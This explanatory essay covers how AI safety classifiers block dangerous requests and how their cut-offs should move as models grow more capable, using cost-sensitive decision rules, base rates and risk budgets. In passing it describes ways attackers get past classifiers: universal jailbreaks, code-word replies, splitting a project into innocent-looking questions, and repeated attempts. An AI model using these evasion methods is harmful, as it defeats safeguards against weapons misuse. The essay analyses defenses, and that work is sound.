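# How safety classifier thresholds should move as AI models become more capable

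## What does a safety classifier do, and what is its cut-off?

A safety classifier is an AI system, usually a small one, that runs beside a larger AI model and scores the larger model's inputs and outputs for danger. If the score is too high, the classifier blocks the exchange. Developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, use classifiers mainly in subjects where helping the wrong person could do great damage, especially biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems.

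Developers train the main model to refuse dangerous requests, but determined users get around that training. A way of prompting that gets past safeguards is called a *jailbreak*, and a *universal* jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. A classifier adds a second barrier against these requests.

A safety classifier's *cut-off* is the score above which it blocks. Engineers also call it the threshold or operating point. Lowering the cut-off stops more attackers, but it also blocks more students, doctors and programmers who have ordinary questions. An attacker who gets past the classifier gains more when the model is more capable, which may be a reason to lower the cut-off as models improve. Whether it should be lowered depends on what the cut-off does inside a working system.

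### One request from start to finish

When someone asks Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, a question about toxicology, classifiers check the question and everything else the model reads. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists stored memory, files and web search results among the things the classifiers check, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. If nothing does, the model begins to answer. The classifiers keep scoring the answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

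After a block, the user gets either a refusal or a *fallback*, in which a less capable model answers instead. Fallback is the default in Anthropic's own apps. Blocked biology questions go from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5, blocked requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8, and the app notifies the user of the switch. Programmers using Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. According to *Refusals and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, later turns in a conversation that has fallen back can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour, so one wrong block can affect several answers.

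Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes slower, offline monitors that back up the real-time classifiers by reviewing exchanges afterwards. These monitors have more time and computing power, so they make fewer mistakes, but they cannot stop an answer that has already been sent. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often its real-time classifiers miss harmful exchanges or flag harmless ones, and to find new jailbreaks to train against.

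### How developers build one

The design goes back to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic. The method starts with a document that lists, in ordinary language, the kinds of content the classifier should catch and the kinds it should leave alone. The paper calls this document a constitution, though a plainer word is *scope*. In the chemical-weapons version, the forbidden content covered acquiring, producing and weaponizing the most tightly controlled chemicals, while school chemistry, common medicines, fireworks and the chemistry of baking were permitted.

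A language model without the usual training to refuse then wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and had another model invent new attacks. They added a pool of harmless text, then further trained existing language models to tell harmful text from harmless. One classifier read the user's prompt. Another read the answer as it came out and estimated, at every word fragment, how likely the whole answer was to turn out harmful. When the estimate passed the cut-off, the system stopped the answer. Across 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the text already on screen when the system blocked the answer was harmful in only 1.17% of cases.

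The paper's headline results come from two different systems. The first was a prototype that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants tried to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, no submitted attack had produced answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which would be unacceptable in a product.

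The second system had smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new cut-offs. In an automated test set, fewer than 5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against it, compared with 86% against the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing. This system was practical to use, but human attackers had so far tested only the first one, which was too strict.

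Later testing filled that gap, with less favorable results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming (paid attempts to break a system) against a first-generation design with practical cut-offs. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses. Four of them yielded answers to every target question, with half the detail an unprotected model would give, after an average of 27 hours of work.

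Their successor system changes three things:

- One classifier reads the question and the answer together. Attackers had been getting the model to reply in code words, which looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the reply.
- A cheap first check passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second one, and refuses nothing by itself.
- The first check is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity. The model has computed those numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing.

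The cascade's two cut-offs serve different purposes. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. When the probe flags a harmless exchange, the second stage can still clear it, so the mistake uses only a little extra computing. A harmful exchange that scores below the first cut-off goes through to the user without a second check, so that cut-off has to be low enough to catch nearly everything suspicious. According to SC Media, Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards use the same two stages.

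Anthropic says the newer system adds roughly 1% to the computing required and refuses 87% less often than the first generation. The saving in computing is well supported, but the drop in refusals looks smaller, about a third, when measured against the 0.073% rate that Cunningham and colleagues also list for the first-generation system they tested. Testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in some 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. At the older system's rate, they would have found three or four serious weaknesses in that many attempts, so the newer system did better, though the numbers are too small to say by how much.

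### Two kinds of error

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a harmless request that it blocks, and a *miss*, or false negative, is a harmful request that it lets through. The number of each depends on the cut-off, the quality of the scores, and the *base rate*, which is the share of all requests that are harmful.

The counts below are invented. They assume a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and scores that run from 0 to 1.

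| Classifier and cut-off | Harmful requests blocked | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| Original, 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 2,000 |
| Original, 0.1 | 97 | 3 | 30,000 |
| Retrained, 0.5 | 92 | 8 | 800 |

Lowering the original classifier's cut-off from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 25 more harmful requests and blocks 1,800 more harmless ones, or 72 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it further to 0.1 stops only 12 more harmful requests and blocks more than 2,300 harmless ones for each. The ratio worsens because the higher cut-offs already catch the harmful requests that are easy to recognize, and the rest are hard to tell from harmless ones, as when a weapons-maker and a toxicologist ask similar questions.

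Each possible cut-off can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the share of harmless requests blocked on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful requests caught on the vertical axis. The points form a curve that starts in the bottom left corner, where the classifier blocks nothing, climbs steeply, then flattens toward the top right corner, where it blocks everything. A perfect classifier would have a point in the top left corner, where it catches every harmful request and blocks no harmless ones.

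The base rate changes the share of blocked requests that are harmful, but it does not change the curve. At a cut-off of 0.5, the original classifier blocks 2,085 requests, of which about one in 25 is harmful. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, the same classifier at the same cut-off would block nearly as many requests, but fewer than one in 200 of them would be harmful. For the same reason, a score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean an even chance that a request is harmful. Developers choose the mix of harmful and harmless examples used in training, and that mix may not match real traffic.

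Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of cut-offs, one for prompts and one for answers. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while holding false positives under fixed limits. One limit was half a percentage point of extra refusals on a set of longer conversations. This is one of several possible rules, and it assumes the limits have already been chosen.

### Three changes that look alike from outside

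When a developer "loosens" or "tightens" its safeguards, any of three things may have happened.

The developer may have moved the cut-off without changing the scores, which reduces one kind of error and increases the other. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that they miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this band of requests the *safety margin*, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Lowering the cut-off is the simplest way to widen the margin, but a developer can also train the classifier to treat borderline material as forbidden.

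A developer can also change a classifier's scope, which is the set of content it is meant to block. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published a list of activities in four bands: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual-use work such as penetration testing (authorized attacks that test a system's defenses), low-risk dual-use work, and benign work such as debugging. *Dual use* means that the same knowledge serves defenders and attackers, or doctors and poisoners. Moving an activity from one band to another can change both what the classifier is for and what counts as a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a block on content outside the scope. Fable 5's scope includes virology, so blocking a virologist's harmless request counts as correct under that definition. A developer could therefore lower its reported false-positive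 rate by widening the scope on paper, without changing the answer any user gets.

Or it may have retrained the classifier so that its scores for harmful and harmless requests lie further apart. This better *separation* moves the whole curve toward the top left corner. In the last row of the table, the cut-off is still 0.5, but misses fall from 15 to 8 and false positives from 2,000 to 800. If the scope stays the same, only better separation can reduce both errors at once.

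Retraining a classifier does not guarantee better separation, however. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported in Fable 5. The new version blocked that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. To show that separation has improved, a developer has to hold one error rate fixed and measure the other. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this when they set their first-generation system and the new question-and-answer classifier to each refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and then counted successful attacks. The rate of serious weaknesses fell by about half, from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that, with false positives held to the same limit, classifiers generally caught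 more attacks when they were larger or trained on more data.

These changes often happen together. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it rewrote the scope and retrained on new examples, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Some of that drop comes from the narrower scope and some from a more accurate classifier, but the 85% figure doesn't separate the two. It also doesn't measure how often the classifier misses harmful requests. On misses, Anthropic reports only that the new version still generally flags harmful and dual-use research.

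### Cut-offs and capability thresholds

The word "threshold" has a second use in AI safety. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models at that level, the company plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers.

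A developer decides whether each model has reached a capability threshold by testing what the model can do. It may add safeguards before it has decided. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stronger safeguards switched on, while it was still working out whether the model needed them. A classifier's cut-off applies to every request and doesn't directly measure the model's ability, so two models past the same capability threshold can have very different cut-offs. The policy commits Anthropic to having a robust classifier but doesn't specify how many harmless requests that classifier should block for each harmful one it stops.

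## Where should the cut-off sit for a given model?

How many harmless requests it is worth blocking to stop one harmful request depends on how much damage each mistake does. Suppose a request has a probability *p* of being harmful. Let *H* be the loss from serving a harmful request, and *B* the loss from blocking a harmless one. Serving the request then has an expected loss of *p* × *H*, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Blocking is cheaper when

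*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If blocking a harmless request were as bad as serving a harmful one, the cut-off would be a probability of 0.5. If serving a harmful request were ten times worse, it would be 1/11, or about 0.09. If it were a million times worse, the cut-off would be about one in a million, and a developer following the rule would knowingly block requests that were almost certainly harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general rule and gives the example of a bank, which can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

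*H* is an average over all possible outcomes of serving a harmful request. Most people who ask for help with a weapon will never build one, so an *H* of $2 million could mean a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to a $20 billion disaster.

An older, related rule comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) explains that, under this rule, the system should abstain when the expected cost of answering exceeds a fixed cost of abstaining. If blocking counts as abstaining and has a fixed cost of *B*, the developer should block when *p* exceeds *B*/*H*. This is almost the same as the earlier cut-off when *H* is far larger than *B*.

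### Bringing in the base rate

Developers rarely know *p* directly. They can more easily measure how often a given score occurs among harmful test examples and among harmless ones. The first frequency divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 20 means the score is 20 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones.

Bayes' theorem connects the two. The odds that a request is harmful, once its score is known, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With π for the base rate, the rule becomes: block when

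likelihood ratio > ((1 − π) / π) × (*B* / *H*).

The best cut-off depends on the number of harmless requests for every harmful one and on the ratio of the loss from a false positive to the loss from a miss. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 as part of signal detection theory, the study of how to pick out signals from noise. The paper also points out that a decision-maker who cannot estimate the two losses separately needs only their ratio.

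In terms of counts, the same rule is that a developer should keep lowering the cut-off as long as stopping each extra harmful request means blocking fewer than *H*/*B* extra harmless ones. With the invented figures in the previous section's table, lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.5 blocked 72 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one stopped, and lowering it again to 0.1 blocked more than 2,300. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, 0.5 is the best of those three settings. If a miss is a million times as bad, 0.1 is the best of the three, and an even lower setting might be better.

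### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, one request in a million is harmful, blocking a harmless request costs $2, and serving a harmful one costs $2 million. Harmless requests are about a million times as common as harmful ones, but a miss costs a million times as much as a false positive, so the two factors cancel and the likelihood ratio at the cut-off is about 1. The developer should therefore block any request whose score is more typical of harmful requests than of harmless ones.

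To turn the required likelihood ratio into a cut-off score, suppose that scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centered on 0 for harmless requests and on 3 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) gives the best cut-off for such scores as d/2 + ln(r)/d, where d is the distance between the centers and r is the required likelihood ratio. With d = 3 and r = 1, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off is 1.5, midway between the centers. About 6.7% of harmless requests score above it, and the same share of harmful requests score below it.

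Of a billion requests, 1,000 are harmful. The classifier blocks 933 of them and misses 67. It also blocks about 67 million harmless requests, so only about one blocked request in 72,000 is harmful.

### The base-rate problem

When the events a detector looks for are rare, most of its alarms can be false even if the cut-off is not too low. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described this problem in systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a site that generates a million log records a day, of which 20 come from real intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means that only about 2% of alarms are real. For two-thirds of them to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to one in 100,000. The detection rate matters much less. At that lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are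 still real if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such systems, which was correct for his site, where a single security officer has to investigate each alarm. Studies of power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most operators would completely distrust an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. Each false alarm therefore makes the officer more likely to ignore a real one. Software that blocks requests automatically does not have this problem, but its false alarms affect users instead by blocking their legitimate requests.

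In the worked example, the classifier is worth its false positives. They cost about $134 million and the remaining misses cost another $134 million, or about $267 million in total. With no classifier, the 1,000 harmful requests would cost $2 billion. The developer blocks about 72,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, and would break even at a million.

For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the cut-off would have to rise to about 5.9, where the classifier would catch only two of the 1,000 harmful requests. A low share of harmful requests among those blocked therefore doesn't, by itself, mean that the cut-off is wrong. It does mean that a block is weak evidence against the user. If a developer banned every blocked user in this example, almost all of the people banned would be innocent.

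The best cut-off also depends on the base rate, which developers can only estimate. The table shows what happens when one number in the example changes and the developer adjusts the cut-off to match.

| Case | Likelihood ratio at cut-off | Score cut-off | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Harmful requests ten times rarer | 10 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% |
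| Harmful requests ten times more common | 0.1 | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% |
| Separation of 4 instead of 3 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Kaivanto and Steel find that the best cut-off also depends heavily on prevalence in medicine. They use a published estimate that a false positive for tuberculosis is 1/400 as bad as a missed case, and calculate the best cut-off on a hypothetical, fairly weak test for populations with different rates of the disease. At a prevalence of 0.05%, their figure for the United States, the best cut-off wrongly flags 1.6% of healthy people. At 0.87%, the rate in Zambia's Lusaka province in 2009, it wrongly flags 78%.

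They conclude that the base rate affects the cut-off much more than the costs do. The difference is smaller for very rare events. When one request in a million is harmful, a tenfold error in the base rate moves the cut-off by the same amount as a tenfold error in *H*. Developers need good estimates of both the base rate and *H*, but the evidence on *H* and *B*, which later sections cover, is thin.

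### What fallback changes

With fallback, a blocked request goes to a weaker model instead of being refused, so *H* and *B* both become differences between the two models. *H* is the extra harm an attacker could do with the stronger model's answer rather than the weaker model's. *B* is what a harmless user loses by getting the weaker model's answer, including any delay or annoyance.

Sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them reduces both *B* and *H*, so it can raise or lower the cut-off. Suppose the weaker model is nearly as good for ordinary questions but much less useful to attackers. In the example, *B* might fall from $2 to $0.20, and *H* from $2 million to $1.8 million. The required likelihood ratio then falls to 0.11, and the cut-off falls from 1.5 to 0.77. The developer diverts 22% of harmless requests instead of refusing 6.7%, and misses 1.3% of harmful ones.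 It can therefore be reasonable to divert a larger share of requests than it would be to refuse.

But if the weaker model would give an attacker most of the same help, switching to it achieves little. With *B* at $0.20 and *H* at only $100,000, the cut-off rises to 1.73, higher than it was for refusals. Kaivanto and Steel describe a medical equivalent, in which detecting a disease that has no effective treatment does little good, however severe the disease is.

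A developer can also use both fallback and refusal, with a higher cut-off for refusal. The same rule sets each cut-off separately. For the lower one, the developer compares the strong model with the weak one, and for the higher one, the weak model with a refusal. The next table uses the first set of fallback numbers, so the weaker model accounts for $200,000 of the $2 million in harm and $1.80 of the $2 in value.

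| Response to high scores | Score cut-off | Total loss per billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $2,000 million |
| Refusal only | 1.50 | $267 million |
| Fallback only | 0.77 | $267 million |
| Fallback, then refusal | 0.77 and 2.23 | $135 million |

With these numbers, combining the two measures halves the loss. About a fifth of harmless users get the weaker model and 1.3% get a refusal. The two measures perform almost equally well on their own here, but with other numbers they might not. Whatever the numbers, the combination can't do worse than either measure alone, because the developer could always disable one by moving its cut-off far enough.

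The formula also implies that the right cut-off can differ between customers, because a wrong block does more harm to a programmer who hasn't set up a fallback than to someone using Anthropic's own apps.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The first version of the rule assumes that the classifier's scores are *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, 30% of requests scored 0.3 are harmful. Training on an artificial mix of examples usually prevents this, but Elkan proves a formula for converting scores to a new base rate. If the scores are accurate for a training set that is half harmful, then in traffic where one request in a million is harmful, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of one in a million, and a score of 0.999 to about one in a thousand. In the worked example, the correct cut-off for this classifier would be 0.5.

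The conversion also assumes that harmful requests in real traffic are like the harmful training examples, only rarer, and that harmless requests are like the harmless examples. Developers have reason to doubt this when much of the training text is synthetic and real attackers keep changing their wording. The assumption is also hard to check, because someone would have to examine millions of requests at the cut-off to learn whether one in a million or one in 100,000 is harmful.

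In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) tested calibration on a public dataset of network traffic. They assumed a missed attack was ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives the cut-off of 0.09 mentioned earlier. In their simulation, calibrated scores with that cut-off produced losses orders of magnitude lower than raw scores with a cut-off of 0.7. But they changed both the scores and the cut-off, so the comparison doesn't show how much calibration contributed. Most of the gain could have come from the lower cut-off.

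A developer can find a good cut-off without calibrated scores, as long as more dangerous requests generally get higher scores. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier gives probabilities that are far too extreme but usually ranks cases correctly, and he suggests finding its cut-off by experiment. For a safety classifier, the developer would lower the cut-off in steps and count how many more harmless and harmful requests each step blocks. This still requires a realistic set of harmful requests and an estimate of how common such requests are.

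### Requests that are not independent

The rule also treats each request as a separate event, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6.7% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who tried ten times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker may also split a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless. In both cases, the loss from a low-scoring request is larger than it appears in isolation.

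The opposite error also occurs sometimes. A project that needs 20 separate answers fails if the classifier blocks any one of them, so a single miss may do little damage. A developer could handle both cases by scoring whole conversations or accounts, but the base rate, *H* and *B* would then have to be defined per conversation or per account.

When staff time is limited, flagging one case can also leave less time for another. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that flag people for a scarce service, such as follow-up care in a hospital, and proves that a cut-off based only on the accuracy of the predictions is generally not the best one. A cut-off that is too high leaves some places unused, while one that is too low lets less urgent cases take places from more urgent ones. In a simulation based on sepsis warnings from eight hospitals,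 commonly used cut-offs lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best cut-off achieved. An automatic block uses no staff time, so this problem matters mainly when people review flagged conversations by hand, since each extra false positive can then delay the discovery of a real attack.

### Putting a price on catastrophe

The assumption most open to dispute is that harm and inconvenience can be measured in the same unit. Elkan mentions units other than money, such as wasted time and the severity of an illness. A 2005 example from the US National Academies uses years of life for both kinds of error in a cancer screening program. Early detection gains half a year, and a false positive carries a risk equal to losing 0.05 years. This works because both errors affect how long patients live. There is no similarly natural unit for comparing an epidemic with the time a chemistry student loses to a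 wrongly blocked request.

Critics can object to the pricing on moral grounds. The people who would die in an attack are mostly not the people who benefit from a more helpful chatbot, and adding up small conveniences until they outweigh mass death may seem the wrong way to decide. Critics can also object that nobody knows *H*. In the worked example, *H* was $2 million, from a one-in-10,000 chance of a $20 billion disaster. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of a $20 trillion disaster raises *H* to $22 million and the share of harmless requests blocked from 6.7% to 24%. No test could confirm or rule out a probability that small, yet it would largely determine the cut-off.

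The usual reply is that a developer who declines to set a relative weight for each kind of error still sets one implicitly. The developer can instead limit the share of harmless requests it blocks and catch as much as it can within that limit, as Anthropic's researchers did with their first classifiers. Or it can set a ceiling on harm, called a risk budget, which the next section covers. Franc and colleagues studied general versions of these choices for classifiers that can decline to answer. They considered minimizing total loss, answering as many cases as possible under a ceiling on average error, and minimizing average error while answering a required share of cases. They proved that the best strategy for all three goals is to answer when the expected loss is below some level and decline when it is above. So for any given traffic, a limit leads to the same cut-off as some choice of weights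 would have. If the traffic changes and the limit stays the same, the implied weights change without anyone having decided to change them.

Rules that look neutral also imply a judgment about how bad each error is. One popular method in medicine picks the cut-off that maximizes the share of sick people detected minus the share of healthy people wrongly flagged. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that this method weights the two errors according to how common the disease is, and he doubts that the result matches what the decision-maker wants. With a base rate of one in a million, the method would treat a miss as about a million times as bad as a false positive, but with a base rate of one in a thousand, it would treat the same miss as only about a thousand times as bad.

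Kaivanto and Steel show how to work backwards from a cut-off to the values that would justify it. Their method can be applied to Anthropic's newer system, which flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal in its trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Assuming that nearly all of those exchanges were harmless, and using the same invented base rate of one in a million and $2 loss per false positive, the system's cut-off is the best one only if *H* is about $9,300 for a separation of 3, or about $350,000 for a separation of 6. If harmful requests are ten times rarer than assumed, both figures are ten times higher.

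The reply therefore has limits. An outsider who doesn't know the base rate or the separation can't work out what trade-off a developer has accepted, and the developer may not know either. Kaivanto and Steel note that the implied values would support a choice but may not be the ones that led anyone to make it. A trade-off also isn't acceptable just because a cut-off implies it. But a developer that has estimated the base rate and the separation can calculate the trade-off its cut-off implies and ask whether it would defend that figure in public.

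## How should the cut-off move when the model becomes more capable?

When harmful requests are rare and scores follow the two bell curves of the earlier example, the best cut-off is

*d*/2 − ln(π × *H* / *B*) / *d*

where *d* is the separation between the curves, π is the base rate, *H* is the loss from a miss and *B* is the loss from blocking a harmless request. The model's capability isn't in the formula. It affects the cut-off only by changing these four quantities, and a stronger model usually changes all of them.

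### What a stronger model changes

A stronger model gives attackers better help, so *H* rises. When blocked requests fall back to a weaker model, *H* is the gap between the two models, which can jump at a single release. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 also covers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Mythos Preview, an earlier model with restricted access. Blocked hacking requests go to Opus 4.8, so *H* depends on the larger gap, between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

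Harmless users also lose more when a developer blocks them, so *B* rises. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biology tasks, which could help people develop medicines as well as weapons. But Elkan points out that multiplying every cost by the same number leaves the best decisions unchanged, as switching from dollars to cents would.

So if *H* and *B* both rise tenfold, the cut-off in the example stays at 1.5, and the developer makes the same mistakes as before. Each mistake costs ten times as much, so the total loss per billion requests rises from $267 million to $2.67 billion. The developer has no reason to be stricter with its current classifier, but it has a much stronger reason to pay for a better one.

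The base rate may rise too. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5's hacking skills make it "uniquely attractive to malicious actors". But a popular new model also brings in many harmless users, and if harmless traffic grows faster than attacks, the base rate falls.

Separation can improve or worsen as models become more capable. Developers can build better classifiers from better models, but the requests they worry about also become harder to judge. A weak model might help only with crude plans, which are easy to recognize, while a strong one can help with professional work, where good and bad purposes look alike. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

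*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measured how many harmful prompts still got an answer at different cut-offs of a filter called Jev. For AdvBench, a test set of mostly blatant requests, the number stayed low across a wide range of cut-offs. For the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which were harder for Jev to classify, it increased substantially as the cut-off rose. A developer that tested only on blatant requests could wrongly conclude that its choice of cut-off hardly mattered.

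### When harm grows faster than value

*H* is most likely to grow faster than *B* when a model first makes a dangerous task feasible. Suppose building a weapon takes five difficult steps, and existing tools help with four of them. An attacker who can't do the fifth can't build the weapon. A model that helps with that step could increase *H* many times over, even if it is only slightly better than its predecessor. Most harmless users gain more gradually, because a somewhat better explanation or a partly correct program still helps them.

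There are exceptions. Drug development can also fail at a single step, so a model that solves that step could make *B* jump as well. *H* includes only what the model adds, so it can fall when other tools provide the same help.

In the example, a tenfold rise in *H*, with nothing else changed, lowers the cut-off from 1.5 to 0.73. The share of harmless requests blocked rises from 6.7% to 23%, and the share of harmful requests missed falls from 6.7% to 1.2%. If the developer had left the cut-off at 1.5, its total loss per billion requests would have been $1.47 billion. Lowering it reduces the loss to about $700 million, although harmless users bear more of that loss than before.

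The table adds other changes to the tenfold rise in harm.

| Change from the original example | Score cut-off | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Harm and lost value both ten times higher | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Harm ten times higher | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% |
| Same, and lost value three times higher | 1.10 | 14% | 2.9% |
| Same harm, and base rate three times higher | 0.37 | 36% | 0.4% |
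| Same harm, and separation of 2 | −0.15 | 56% | 1.6% |
| Same harm, and separation of 4 | 1.42 | 7.7% | 0.5% |

Separation has the largest effect. When harm is ten times higher, the developer blocks more than half of harmless requests at a separation of 2 but about one in 13 at a separation of 4.

### Why strictness can peak at a release

The total loss in the last row of the table, about $254 million, is also lower than it was before the model improved, because better separation more than made up for the tenfold rise in harm. If harm rises all at once when the model is released and the classifier improves over the following months, the best cut-off drops at release and then climbs most of the way back.

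The developer could instead hold the model back until the classifier is ready, but a delay keeps users from using the model for any subject, while a strict launch restricts only the blocked subject. Anthropic gave this reason for launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, saying the alternative was a delay of weeks or months. It loosened the biology safeguards two months later. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and that the company had said in June it was starting conservatively.

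That sequence fits the theory, but commercial pressure could also produce it. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

A developer with a better classifier also has to decide how to use the improvement. Swets and colleagues describe a statistical aid that helped general radiologists judge mammograms. In 1,000 cases at a referral hospital, it could have found 42 more cancers or prevented 82 false alarms, depending on the cut-off. In the example with harm ten times higher, raising separation from 3 to 4 gives the developer a similar choice:

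| Use of the improvement | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Total loss per billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to block fewer harmless requests | 4.2% | 1.2% | $317 million |
| Only to miss fewer harmful ones | 23% | 0.05% | $475 million |
| Best cut-off | 7.7% | 0.5% | $254 million |

The best cut-off reduces both misses and false alarms. A developer that keeps its miss rate constant and uses the whole improvement to reduce false alarms will please users most, but it could have prevented more harm with only a few more false alarms.

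### A ceiling on harm

Weighing the two errors against each other lets expected harm rise if preventing it would cost too much. When *H* rises tenfold in the example, misses fall less than sixfold, so the expected harm from them grows from $134 million to $234 million per billion requests. Someone who thinks $134 million was already the most harm a company may impose on others will reject this result.

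A *risk budget* rules it out by setting a fixed ceiling on the expected harm from misses. The developer must choose a cut-off that keeps expected harm under the ceiling, however many harmless requests it blocks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses such ceilings for decisions about developing and releasing AI systems, and gives examples from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once per billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable if it exceeds one in 10,000 per plant per year.

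The idea is related to 1933 work by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who studied how to keep one kind of error below a fixed rate while making the other as rare as possible. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, consider this approach more natural than assigning a weight to each kind of error when people can't agree on the weights, or when assigning them would be morally unacceptable. Their example is cancer diagnosis, where the error to limit is telling a sick patient that they are healthy.

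However, a fixed error rate ignores capability. If a developer always let 6.7% of harmful requests through, a model that made each miss ten times worse would cause ten times the expected harm. A risk budget fixes the expected harm, so the miss rate has to fall as *H* rises. If the budget in the example is $134 million per billion requests and *H* rises tenfold, the miss rate must fall to 0.67%. At a separation of 3, this requires a cut-off of 0.53, which blocks 30% of harmless requests.

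The next table compares the two rules at a separation of 3.

| Harm per miss | Weighing: blocked / missed | Budget: blocked / missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.7% / 6.7% | 6.7% / 6.7% |
| 10 times higher | 23% / 1.2% | 30% / 0.67% |
| 100 times higher | 51% / 0.12% | 58% / 0.067% |
| 1,000 times higher | 79% / 0.007% | 79% / 0.007% |

The budget is sometimes less strict than the weighing rule. At a separation of 4 and with harm ten times higher, a developer can meet the budget by blocking about 6% of harmless requests, while the weighing rule would have it block 7.7% and miss fewer harmful ones. Under the budget, a developer below its ceiling has no reason to prevent more harm, even if that would mean blocking few extra harmless requests. Following the budget amounts to acting as if a $20 million miss cost $37 million when the classifier is weak and $13 million when it is strong, and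 it's hard to see why the badness of an attack should depend on the quality of the classifier.

The two rules also differ when usage grows. If the numbers of harmless and harmful requests both double, the weighing rule does not change the cut-off. A fixed total budget requires the miss rate to halve again, to 0.33%, which would mean blocking 39% of harmless requests. That could be sensible if the budget represents what society will tolerate from one company, but it would penalize a developer for being popular, and its users might move to a less careful competitor.

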